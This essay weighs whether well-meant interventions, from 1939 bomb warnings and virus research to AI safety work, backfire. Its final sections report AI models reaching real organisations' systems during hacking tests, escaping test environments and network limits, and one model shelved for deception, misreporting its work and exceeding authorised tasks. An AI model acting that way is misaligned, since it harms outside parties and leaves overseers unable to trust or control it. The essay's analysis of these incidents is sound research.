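Damage to a field's reputation is one of the main harmful side effects. 80,000 Hours imagines a founder who visits every likely donor before thinking through the obvious objections. The donors turn the project down and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. Mediocre work can also put people off a small field, since a weak paper may be the first a promising student reads. But Dalton pointed out that a successful charity makes its donors think better of other effective charities.

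Projects also take money and staff from one another. Suppose a grant would otherwise go to a project that does 6 units of good. If a project that does 2 units wins it because its founder is a brilliant fundraiser, the cause loses 4 units, even though the winning project is useful. If a project that does 10 units wins, the cause gains 4. Diversion does harm only when a project is worse than the one it displaces. 80,000 Hours thinks the danger is greatest when a founder is unusually persuasive or exaggerates results, when donors can't tell which projects are best, and when the money would otherwise have gone to something good. Dalton thought the need to raise money offers some protection, because founders must convince donors and recruits that a project is worthwhile.

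A project can displace others without taking any of their money. After 80,000 Hours announced that it would research how to do good with a career, others in effective altruism put off starting similar projects. 80,000 Hours has also heard from people who decided not to found a local group because one already existed, but that group then became inactive. Capable people also do harm when they make the opposite mistake of noticing a gap and leaving it to somebody better. New projects also take up other people's time. Dalton described one organisation whose spammy marketing forced senior staff elsewhere to spend time working out how to stop it.

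The helpful side effects Dalton and Vollmer listed include skills, new supporters and knowledge of what works. Knowledge is especially valuable because many people can use it at once. If twenty local groups try different approaches, all of them can copy the best one. Founders gain skills and knowledge even when their project fails, so these benefits are fairly dependable, though usually modest. A scandal or a dangerous disclosure is much less common but can hurt everyone in a field. If this is right, harmful side effects could be rarer than helpful ones and still outweigh them.

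### A few enormous harms

People usually argue that rare, enormous benefits exist by citing extreme examples, systematic studies of how much interventions differ, and the inefficiency of the market for charity. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea apply all three arguments to rare, enormous harms. The argument from market inefficiency is perhaps the most convincing. A company that makes its customers worse off tends to lose them, but a charity's donors seldom experience its results, so a harmful charity can keep growing.

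They also argue that large effects come about when many quantities multiply together. The benefit of giving out malaria nets, for example, is the product of many separate quantities, and when such quantities are independent, their products tend to have a few enormous values. Suppose ten factors determine the size of a project's effect, and each is equally likely to double it or halve it. The median project has an effect of 1, the average is 9.3, and the largest 5 per cent or so of projects account for about two thirds of the total effect.

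This concerns only the size of effects, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. Something else has to determine whether a project helps or hurts. If one project in ten does harm, regardless of size, the harms are as skewed as the benefits, but the average project still does good. The result changes if the largest projects go wrong more often. If they did harm three times in four and every smaller project did good, the total would be slightly negative, even though 96 per cent of projects did good.

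So the dispute is about whether scale makes mistakes more likely. Large projects usually receive more scrutiny, but 80,000 Hours warns that people become less willing to contradict a founder who has succeeded. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that, before anyone has studied an intervention, our uncertainty about its value should cover many orders of magnitude. That is a reason to take extreme harm seriously, but uncertainty that extends equally far in both directions doesn't favour either harm or benefit.

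They conclude that sometimes the best thing an altruist can do is stop someone, possibly themselves, from launching a terrible project. This seems right, but by the same argument, stopping someone can also do great harm. If an altruist talks a founder out of one of the rare, enormously valuable projects, the harm equals all the good that project would have done.

### The warnings of 1939

The best-known candidate for an enormous harm is the atomic bomb, which several scientists promoted because they feared Germany would build one first. After German chemists announced the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He first wanted to warn Belgium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). He then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein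 signed, and the economist Alexander Sachs presented its conclusions to Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. By November, an advisory committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for further experiments, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Germany had never come close to making one. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". On the simplest reading, people who wanted to protect the world from the atomic bomb created it.

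Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers it undoubtedly vital, and *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* describes a slow "chain reaction" from the letter to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that much would have changed without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others. By early 1941 the committee that followed the letter had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. The pressure to build one came from Britain, whose MAUD Committee thought it would be much easier than the American committee had. It sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this, and the research became a serious weapons project only after that.

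If Wellerstein is right, some of the responsibility shifts from Einstein and Szilard to other well-meaning people. The MAUD Committee grew out of a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham who also feared a German bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat set off the British project on his own. He realised in 1939 that a uranium explosion might be possible and resolved to tell nobody, but he changed his mind when war broke out and confided in colleagues. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum usually gets more of the credit.

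Rotblat later joined the Manhattan Project. The introduction to Rotblat in *Rotblat Account* explains that he wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In late 1944 an American intelligence team entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. The New York Review of Books reports that this news made Rotblat leave, and that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why. The project continued without its original justification. A warning can therefore do more harm than its author expects, because the response to it can continue after the danger has passed.

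Whether these warnings raised existential risk depends on what would have happened in the long run without them. Physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually. A delay of a few years might have given time to establish international control, or it might have let Stalin get the bomb first. Historians also dispute whether nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. Bostrom and colleagues think it may still be too soon to say whether Rotblat's decision was a mistake.

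The case is weaker evidence about unforeseen effects than it looks, because the people giving the warnings knew that a bomb would be terrible. Sachs told Roosevelt that people would certainly release atomic energy one day, and that he could only hope they wouldn't use it exclusively to blow up their neighbours. Those giving the warnings misjudged how likely Germany was to build a bomb, but their fear was reasonable given what they knew in 1939.

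### When true information does harm

Rotblat kept quiet because of an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. How much harm a disclosure does depends on how long the information would otherwise have stayed secret. Wellerstein quotes a letter that the physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote just after the war. Lawrence thought the Americans would have discovered fission within a few weeks if the Germans had kept their discovery quiet, because one of his colleagues had already been close to finding it.

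Keeping other results secret may have mattered more. In early 1939 Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris kept publishing, and within days of one of its papers two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives. The following year American physicists began withholding results, including a measurement which suggested that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists, misled by their own measurement, chose heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Historians dispute how much this slowed them.

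Warnings about biological weapons can also reach people who want to use them. In the late 1990s American officials spoke publicly about the threat, partly to win support for better defences. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that he and his colleagues had become aware of such weapons only because their enemies kept saying they were easy to make. A reporter found the memo on a computer in Kabul two years later. By then al-Qaeda had started a small programme and recruited trained scientists, but there is no good evidence that it ever had a usable biological weapon.

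Al-Qaeda might have had the idea without the warnings. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, and newspapers around the world covered the attack. The same warnings also helped to bring in money for vaccines and disease surveillance. Still, Zawahiri's memo is unusual evidence, because hostile readers of a warning rarely record what they learned from it. A ban can also draw attention to a weapon. Shirō Ishii, who built up Japan's biological weapons programme before the Second World War, reportedly argued that the weapons must be effective because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited them. But Ishii was looking for reasons to fund his programme and would probably have found others.

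The dispute over dangerous virus research concerns accidents as well as information. By 2011 two laboratories, one Dutch and one American, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which changes to look for in nature. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out important details, but later supported publishing revised papers, which appeared in 2012.

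No known accident or attack has resulted from those papers. Supporters say they help health agencies decide which wild strains to worry about. Critics reply that safer experiments could have provided most of the useful information, and that the benefits don't justify even a small chance of a pandemic. The two sides also disagree about what would have happened without the papers, because the virus could acquire similar changes naturally and other laboratories could do the same work.

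The American rules have changed repeatedly. The government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a special review for research likely to produce more dangerous pandemic pathogens. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to write a replacement and directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. Suspending federal funding may prevent an accident, or it may have the side effect of pushing the work towards private laboratories and countries with looser supervision.

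The 1977 flu pandemic may be a real case of public health work backfiring. An H1N1 strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned almost unchanged, which suggests that it had been stored in a freezer. Some scientists suspect a laboratory accident and others a vaccine trial. If it was a trial, people trying to protect the public started a pandemic, though a fairly mild one. Scientists and intelligence agencies also disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, research intended to prevent pandemics might have caused one that killed millions of people, but nobody has established that.

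### Asteroids as a danger and as a weapon

Ord's worry that deflection technology could send an asteroid towards the Earth predates the technology. Sagan and Ostro (1994) examined it in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people, but such a collision happens only once every few hundred thousand years. They put the odds against discovering an asteroid of that size on a collision course during the twenty-first century at about 5,000 to 1.

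The most widely discussed defence was to nudge an asteroid off course by setting off a series of nuclear explosions near it. Sagan and Ostro thought that aiming a harmless asteroid at the Earth would be harder than deflecting a dangerous one, but not by orders of magnitude. One known asteroid, 1991 OA, would pass close enough in 2070 for about 60 megatons of explosions to redirect it into the Earth. They thought misuse "probably much" more likely than a natural impact, given that people like Hitler and Stalin had governed modern states. Some in the defence establishment found nuclear deflection attractive at a time of shrinking budgets. A three-day workshop at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had produced no clear statement that the technology might be dangerous.

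*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, makes the best case against this fear. A defender can protect the Earth by pushing an asteroid almost anywhere else, whereas an attacker has to hit one small target. The attack would take months, and other countries could see it coming and push the asteroid away again. The impact might also devastate the attacker's own country. Even someone who wanted to kill nearly everybody would find other weapons cheaper. Founders Pledge therefore considers asteroid weapons unlikely, though somewhat more likely if people settle other parts of the solar system.

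This is convincing about armies, but for a deflection system to be worth having, misuse must be less likely than a natural impact, which is already very unlikely. Suppose the natural risk is one in 5,000 per century. If astronomers find 95 per cent of the large asteroids and none is on course to hit us, the remaining risk is about one in 100,000. A perfect deflection system would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of somebody causing an equally bad impact by more than one in 100,000 per century. It is hard to be confident about a probability that small. But Sagan and Ostro expected telescopes, heavy rockets and nuclear weapons to spread anyway, so an asteroid-defence programme would be responsible for only part of the danger.

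Nobody has settled the question, but NASA has already tested asteroid deflection. In 2022 it deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* discusses the test in light of Sagan's worry, and Open Forum's *Planet wars* calls for a ban on any single government or company changing an asteroid's orbit. DART has caused no known harm, but it also hasn't prevented an impact, because its target posed no threat.

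Sagan and Ostro supported asteroid surveys, which seem to be among the safest interventions against any existential risk. One $300 million proposal at the time would have used six telescopes to find more than 95 per cent of the asteroids at least a kilometre across within thirty years. Astronomers have since found well over 90 per cent of them, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Founders Pledge quotes Toby Ord's judgement that humanity has handled this existential risk better than any other.

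So far the surveys have not prevented a catastrophe, because no large asteroid was coming, but they would have given decades of warning if one had been. They also have side effects. When astronomers knew of only about a hundred large asteroids, Sagan and Ostro expected one to pass close enough for misuse about once a century. A catalogue of 2,000 would give an attacker twenty times as many opportunities. Sagan and Ostro also worried that news of thousands of near misses would frighten the public into demanding deflection technology too soon. They still thought the surveys worthwhile, because finding out whether an impact was coming mattered more than either drawback.

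### Securing and limiting nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries, and some bomb-making material was stored at poorly protected sites. The United States began paying for locks, fences, secure transport and the dismantling of missiles, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. In 1994, an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for many bombs.

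The danger was real, since police caught several smugglers with small quantities of weapons-grade material in the 1990s. But nobody knows how many larger thefts would have occurred without the programme. Some American critics complained that the money allowed Russia to spend more of its own on new weapons. People also disagree about whether Ukraine should have given up its warheads, which it did in return for assurances about its borders that Russia later broke. Some think the weapons would have deterred Russia. Others answer that Moscow controlled the launch codes, and that a Ukrainian attempt to take control might have led to war much sooner. This dispute hardly affects the case for securing poorly guarded uranium.

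Arms control has a longer and more mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped, though historians disagree about how much. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan gave those countries less reason to build a bomb, and others may have found the cost too high. The number of warheads has also fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, partly because of treaties and partly because the Cold War ended.

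Some arms control agreements had perverse effects. The first major agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both superpowers could keep adding warheads to each missile. In the same year, governments agreed to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, apparently in part because some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. But without the treaty, Soviet leaders might have expanded the programme anyway, and later governments might have built programmes that the ban discouraged. I think arms control has probably lowered existential risk overall, because the fall in warheads and the slow spread of nuclear weapons matter more than these perverse effects.

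### Why striking cases don't give a rate

Anyone could add to either side of this list. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 interventions do some good and 400 do some harm. If writers describe one in ten of the harmful ones but only one in sixty of the helpful ones, readers will hear about 40 harms and 10 successes, even though most interventions helped. Uneventful successes, such as a locked warehouse that nobody robs, are especially easy to overlook. Organisations that publicise their achievements and keep quiet about their failures create the opposite bias.

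A fair sample can also mislead if Kokotajlo and Oprea are right about rare, enormous harms. Suppose one intervention in a thousand loses 2,000 units and every other one gains 1. The average result is about −1, but someone who studied a hundred random interventions would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing only successes. Rare, enormous benefits would cause the opposite mistake. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose the interventions before anyone knew the results, follow all of them, and estimate what would have happened without each. Even then, their sample could miss the few interventions that mattered most.

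## Has work on AI safety lowered the risk from AI?

The final result of AI safety work is not yet known, because no AI system has caused an existential catastrophe and the danger has not passed. The field includes research on making AI systems do what people intend (called alignment), tests for dangerous abilities, and work on laws and company policy. Some people in the field suspect that it has made the danger worse, mainly by helping companies build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it.

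### Companies founded partly out of concern

In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (June 2026), Elias Schmied says the most infamous charge is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The history partly supports the charge. Two of DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, its first major investor, through a conference run by the organisation now called MIRI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others set up OpenAI the next year, partly because they didn't trust Google to develop advanced AI alone. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, also citing safety. People who feared that somebody else would build a dangerous technology decided to build it themselves, as happened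 after the 1939 warnings about a German atomic bomb.

How much harm this did depends on when powerful AI would otherwise have arrived. The boom in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, began with an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto in 2012. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Worries about safety had little to do with either advance, so the three companies probably sped up the arrival of powerful AI rather than making it possible. Nobody knows whether they sped it up by months or years.

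Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, a figure invented for comparison. If the companies brought powerful AI forward by three years, they would have to lower the risk by three points in other ways to offset the lost preparation.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said a leading AI company can do a lot of good by developing safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, trying out rules that governments could later impose, and gathering evidence about what advanced AI can do. He said many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, so he rejects the common view that every company would like to slow down and races only because the others do. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly and the overall result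 would be bad. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and one of its founders, so he has a large financial stake in the answer.

His argument is a better defence of staying in the industry than of having entered it. It assumes that many companies now want to win. There were far fewer in 2015, and investors funded the others partly because OpenAI succeeded. He also grants that people who joined for safety reasons add to the talent making AI more capable. On the other hand, if none of the three companies existed, the leading AI developer might be one whose managers had never taken the danger seriously. Founding these companies could still have been a serious mistake, even if closing one today would make things worse.

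### Training on human feedback

Another charge concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards controlling AI systems whose work people can't easily check. But a model that does what its users want is also easier to sell. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Two months later, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to analysts at the bank UBS.

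Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), within a few months of ChatGPT's release. He argued that other training methods worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would only have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

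Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and thought its release had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of investment in research. Christiano found this implausible at first, but part of the disagreement was about how much was being invested in AI overall. Habryka put that year's total at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano could accept an increase of that size, and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

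At one percentage point of risk per year, Christiano's highest figure of four weeks adds about 0.08 points. Habryka thought the money that ChatGPT attracted was perhaps three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. Multiplying by five gives about 0.4 points. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which this calculation leaves out. Even so, the likely harm from RLHF is much smaller than the possible harm from founding the companies.

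The two also disagreed about how much credit or blame belonged to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations. A later comment cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023, as evidence that RLHF was essential to a successful product, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

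Christiano's argument that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway reduces the benefits of his work as well as its harms. One commenter objected that, if the argument is right, his work achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters. That is true, but it applies equally to speeding up AI development. His work was then good on balance only if the early start helped safety more than it helped business.

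He thought this work had lowered the risk. Researchers could now study how RLHF fails, and they had learned to turn ideas about alignment into working systems. More ambitious proposals use many of the same components. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once AI systems came closer to being dangerous, so losing a few weeks in 2022 would matter less than losing them later. But he accepted that most of the benefits disappear if this approach to alignment cannot work, and he called that a potentially powerful argument against RLHF. The size of the benefit therefore depends on whether the approach can work, which is an open scientific question that can't be settled by how fast ChatGPT grew.

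### Problems that executives can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) extended the worry to much more of the field. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so they may allow the system's release without noticing that the problem remains. Dai concluded that work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value, because solving them brings the release forward and leaves less time to find and solve the illegible ones.

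The argument depends heavily on whether executives would wait. In a simple example, one visible problem and one hidden problem each have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if unsolved when the system is released. The hidden problem has a 5 per cent chance of being solved each year. Extra researchers would solve the visible problem in five years instead of ten.

| What executives do | Risk with the extra researchers | Risk without them |
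|---|---|---|
| Wait until the visible problem is solved | 23% | 18% |
| Release the system in year five regardless | 23% | 46% |

The extra researchers raise the risk by about 5 points if executives wait, because the hidden problem has had five fewer years of attention, but lower it by 23 points if executives don't wait. On average, they raise the risk only if the chance that executives would wait is above about 81 per cent.

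Several commenters doubted that it is anywhere near that high. One noted that the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competitive pressure would lead to a release even if the company had clear evidence of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up a release. That narrows the argument to problems that vary a good deal in how dangerous they are. His examples included a political slant that xAI's owners dislike and a willingness to help terrorists make biological weapons. Fixing the first removes a commercial obstacle but hardly any existential risk, whereas fixing the second may prevent a catastrophe. If the visible problem in the numerical example had only a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the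 extra work would do harm whenever the chance of waiting was above about 42 per cent. The charge is therefore most convincing against work that makes a product acceptable without making it much safer.

Other objections concern how research develops. Dai read Christiano's defence of RLHF as a claim that people must solve some visible problems before they can make progress on hidden ones. He asked whether even less visible problems would be safer to work on. A commenter replied that problems often become visible gradually, and that trying to solve a partly understood problem can help others see it. Another commenter thought that work on visible problems does more damage than Dai suggested because it often makes the hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. A model trained to give answers that people like may learn to hide faults that they would dislike. Christiano had already replied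 to a version of this argument in 2023. He said that researchers could still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of such faults for study.

Dai advised making hidden problems visible, which he considered almost as good as solving them. In a follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he listed many that he had tried to explain, including the danger that AI will concentrate power and the "human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good". His advice also applies to campaigners. He thought MIRI relied too much on the danger that AI systems with the wrong goals will take over. If somebody appeared to solve that problem, the public might see no reason to hold AI back, even though other dangers remained.

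### What people in the field believe

Karnofsky put the chance that a given piece of AI safety work does good at "50+ε%", where ε is a very small amount. One of his reasons was that research can mislead the people it is meant to help. A promising method for detecting whether an AI system is scheming might draw researchers away from a better one, or persuade a company that it has solved the problem when it hasn't. Better control over AI could also help a small group of people seize power, and spreading AI widely to prevent that might make the technology harder to restrain. Good researchers can also do harm by annoying the wrong person.

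Wiblin objected that if everyone in the field doubled their efforts, the result would surely be more than 51 per cent likely to be good. Karnofsky agreed, because the errors of many people partly cancel out. If projects are equally important, their results are independent, and each has a 51 per cent chance of doing good, then 101 projects have about a 58 per cent chance of doing more good than harm in total, and 10,000 have about a 98 per cent chance. But if all of them depend on one assumption that has a 51 per cent chance of being right, adding projects doesn't improve the odds. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers and work for a small number of organisations, so the field probably falls between these two cases.

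Schmied's rough estimate of 60 per cent is for the field as a whole. He said he held it with "very low credal resilience", meaning that a little new evidence could change his mind. The possible harms he lists include campaigners turning people against their cause, regulation making a war between great powers more likely, and companies using weak safety research to reassure the public. He also lists the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration and that controlling them could harm them or make them hostile. He left out some familiar worries, such as failed predictions of doom destroying the field's credibility, because he didn't find them plausible.

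If RLHF sped up AI by weeks and the founding of the companies sped it up by years, the estimate for the whole field depends far more on the companies. The baseline is also hardest to establish for them. Schmied's 60 per cent confidence seems about as high as the evidence allows.

Habryka is more pessimistic, but about efforts to build the effective altruism community. In June 2024, he wrote in the forum thread *JWS's Quick takes* (JWS, 2023) that most of these efforts were doing more harm than good. He thought effective altruism was irrelevant to what he cares about in about 50 per cent of possible worlds, bad in 30 per cent and good in 20 per cent. He also expected the harm in a typical bad case to be larger than the benefit in a typical good one, so his estimates imply a negative expected value. He feared, among other things, that the movement would speed up AI by helping the companies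 that develop it, and that it would lend the reputation of thoughtful, well-meaning people to leaders who didn't deserve it.

Habryka described himself as extremely unconfident and said he had changed his mind often. He was also still helping to choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund that supports AI safety and other work, and thought the fund was probably doing good overall. JWS suggested he resign. Habryka answered that if everyone who came to think a movement was harmful left it, the people remaining would be those least likely to fix it. That is a reasonable worry, and such departures would also tend to make the field look better than it is in a survey of current AI safety workers.

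### Can the work be good without being reliably good?

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, debated online how much confidence AI safety work needs. Ngo said only two kinds seem robustly good to him, meaning he expects them to do good under any reasonable set of assumptions. One is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions. The other is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI system. He was unsure whether RLHF, safety tests and almost all policy work are good, bad or neutral, even on average.

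Shah replied that any action might make things worse, including a donation to a malaria charity. He would accept that any reasonable group of AI safety researchers, or all of them together, has at least a 10 per cent chance of doing harm. But he expected the practical work that Ngo doubts to lower the risk substantially on average, which would justify it even if some of it backfires.

That answers someone who wants certainty, but Ngo's complaint was also about the expected value itself. If a project has a positive expected value under one reasonable set of assumptions and a negative one under another, admitting that it might backfire doesn't help to choose between those assumptions. Shah found the complaint ambiguous and asked whether Ngo thought the expected value was close to zero or preferred safer bets.

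Their deeper disagreement is about how problems get solved. Ngo wants research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, because researchers might then know in advance that a method will work. He thinks practical fixes depend partly on luck, and that trying to get lucky can easily do harm. Shah thinks most progress in the world comes from such practical work. He also found it odd that Ngo put the risk of catastrophe below 50 per cent but expected so little from practical work, since on the logistic success curve efforts make the most difference when the outcome is in doubt.

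Shah's position seems stronger on whether to do the work at all. A rule that permits only robustly good projects is hard to satisfy, and even the projects Ngo favours may fail it. Schmied notes that some people now worry that interpretability will speed up AI progress, as others worried that RLHF would. But Shah is confident in practical work because of its record in other fields, where people usually discover their mistakes and can try again. Shah and Ngo disagree about whether AI will allow that.

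### When the tests caused the harm

Two events in 2026 provide more concrete evidence. Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can hack into computers to learn how dangerous it is. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that several of its models had broken out of a test environment.

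Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old test records. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found breaches in six. The models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions wrongly said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this to a mistake in setting up an environment that another organisation had provided. Testers had also switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, because the safeguards would have hidden what the models could do.

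Here, safety work clearly caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, though on a small scale. Without the tests, nobody would have attacked those three organisations in that way. A commenter on Schmied's list had warned that security software often needs special access to the systems it protects, so a fault in the software can give attackers a new way in. Research on dangerous flu viruses carries a similar risk.

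The breaches occurred in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. That is rare, but companies run many tests, and at the same rate a million runs would include about 43 with breaches. Breaches by more capable models could also do more harm. But the tests gave Anthropic useful information. A company that never tested its models might have learned about their hacking abilities only after selling them to the public, when there would be many more possible victims. The three incidents are a much better reason to isolate tests properly than to stop testing.

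### A model that OpenAI didn't release

The other event is among the best evidence that safety work can change what a company does. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always report accurately what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

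OpenAI might have released the model if people hadn't designed tests for deception and persuaded the company to take the results seriously. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. The company was also under scrutiny after its agents gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test in July. And if concern about safety helped to create OpenAI, the model might not have existed without the safety field.

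The decision also supports part of Dai's argument, because executives did wait when they could see a problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model. Researchers who fix its visible faults may therefore hasten the release of a more capable system with hidden ones. Still, deception and disregard for limits are among the faults that could make a powerful AI system catastrophic, so fixing them would remove much more danger than fixing a fault that only embarrassed the company. One company's decision also can't show that executives would wait 81 per cent of the time, especially if a rival were about to release a better model.

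Cancelling a model's launch does not remove the danger from training and testing it inside the company. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests, and an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. In September, after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, OpenAI stopped the training run involved and, as Digital Trends reports, paused the training, testing and other use of its most capable systems wherever they could use external tools.

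## Can anyone tell whether the work helped?

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may have prevented a disaster, or the model may have been harmless, and probably nobody will ever find out which. People who try to prevent catastrophes usually have this problem, because success looks the same as if there had never been any danger.

Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented serious failures or wasted most of the money. Sceptics point to countries that spent much less and also had few problems. Others answer that those countries relied less on computers and often ran software that somebody else had already repaired.

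### A century in which nothing happens

Suppose an intervention would, if it worked, cut the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which would be an enormous success. The chance of a century without catastrophe is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, if it works and 0.98^100, or 13 per cent, if it has no effect. A century without catastrophe is therefore only about 2.8 times as likely if the intervention works. Someone who started with even odds that it worked would be 73 per cent sure after a hundred years without catastrophe, and less than 53 per cent sure after ten. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 290 years without catastrophe.

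Most projects do far less than this. If a project cuts the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, a century without catastrophe becomes about 1 per cent more likely. Nobody could tell by waiting whether the project had lowered the risk, left it unchanged, or raised it by the same amount.

Some people think even these figures are too generous, because anyone who looks back on a century will find that humanity survived it, whatever the risk was. On this view, they can't infer from their survival whether the intervention worked, and the 2.8 falls to 1. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a related effect, the "anthropic shadow", in which the record of past disasters contains too few of the kind that would have left nobody to study it.

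The philosopher John Leslie told a story that suggests the opposite. Fifty marksmen fire at a condemned prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

Following Leslie, we can imagine a thousand worlds where the intervention works and a thousand where it does nothing. After a century, people survive in about 366 of the first group and 133 of the second. All the survivors see the same clean record, but the intervention worked in 73 per cent of their worlds, which is the figure we started with. An opponent can reply that there is only one world, and that its inhabitants could never have found themselves dead. Leslie's side seems to have the better argument, since someone could write down both predictions before the century began, and the fact that only survivors could check them would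 not change them.

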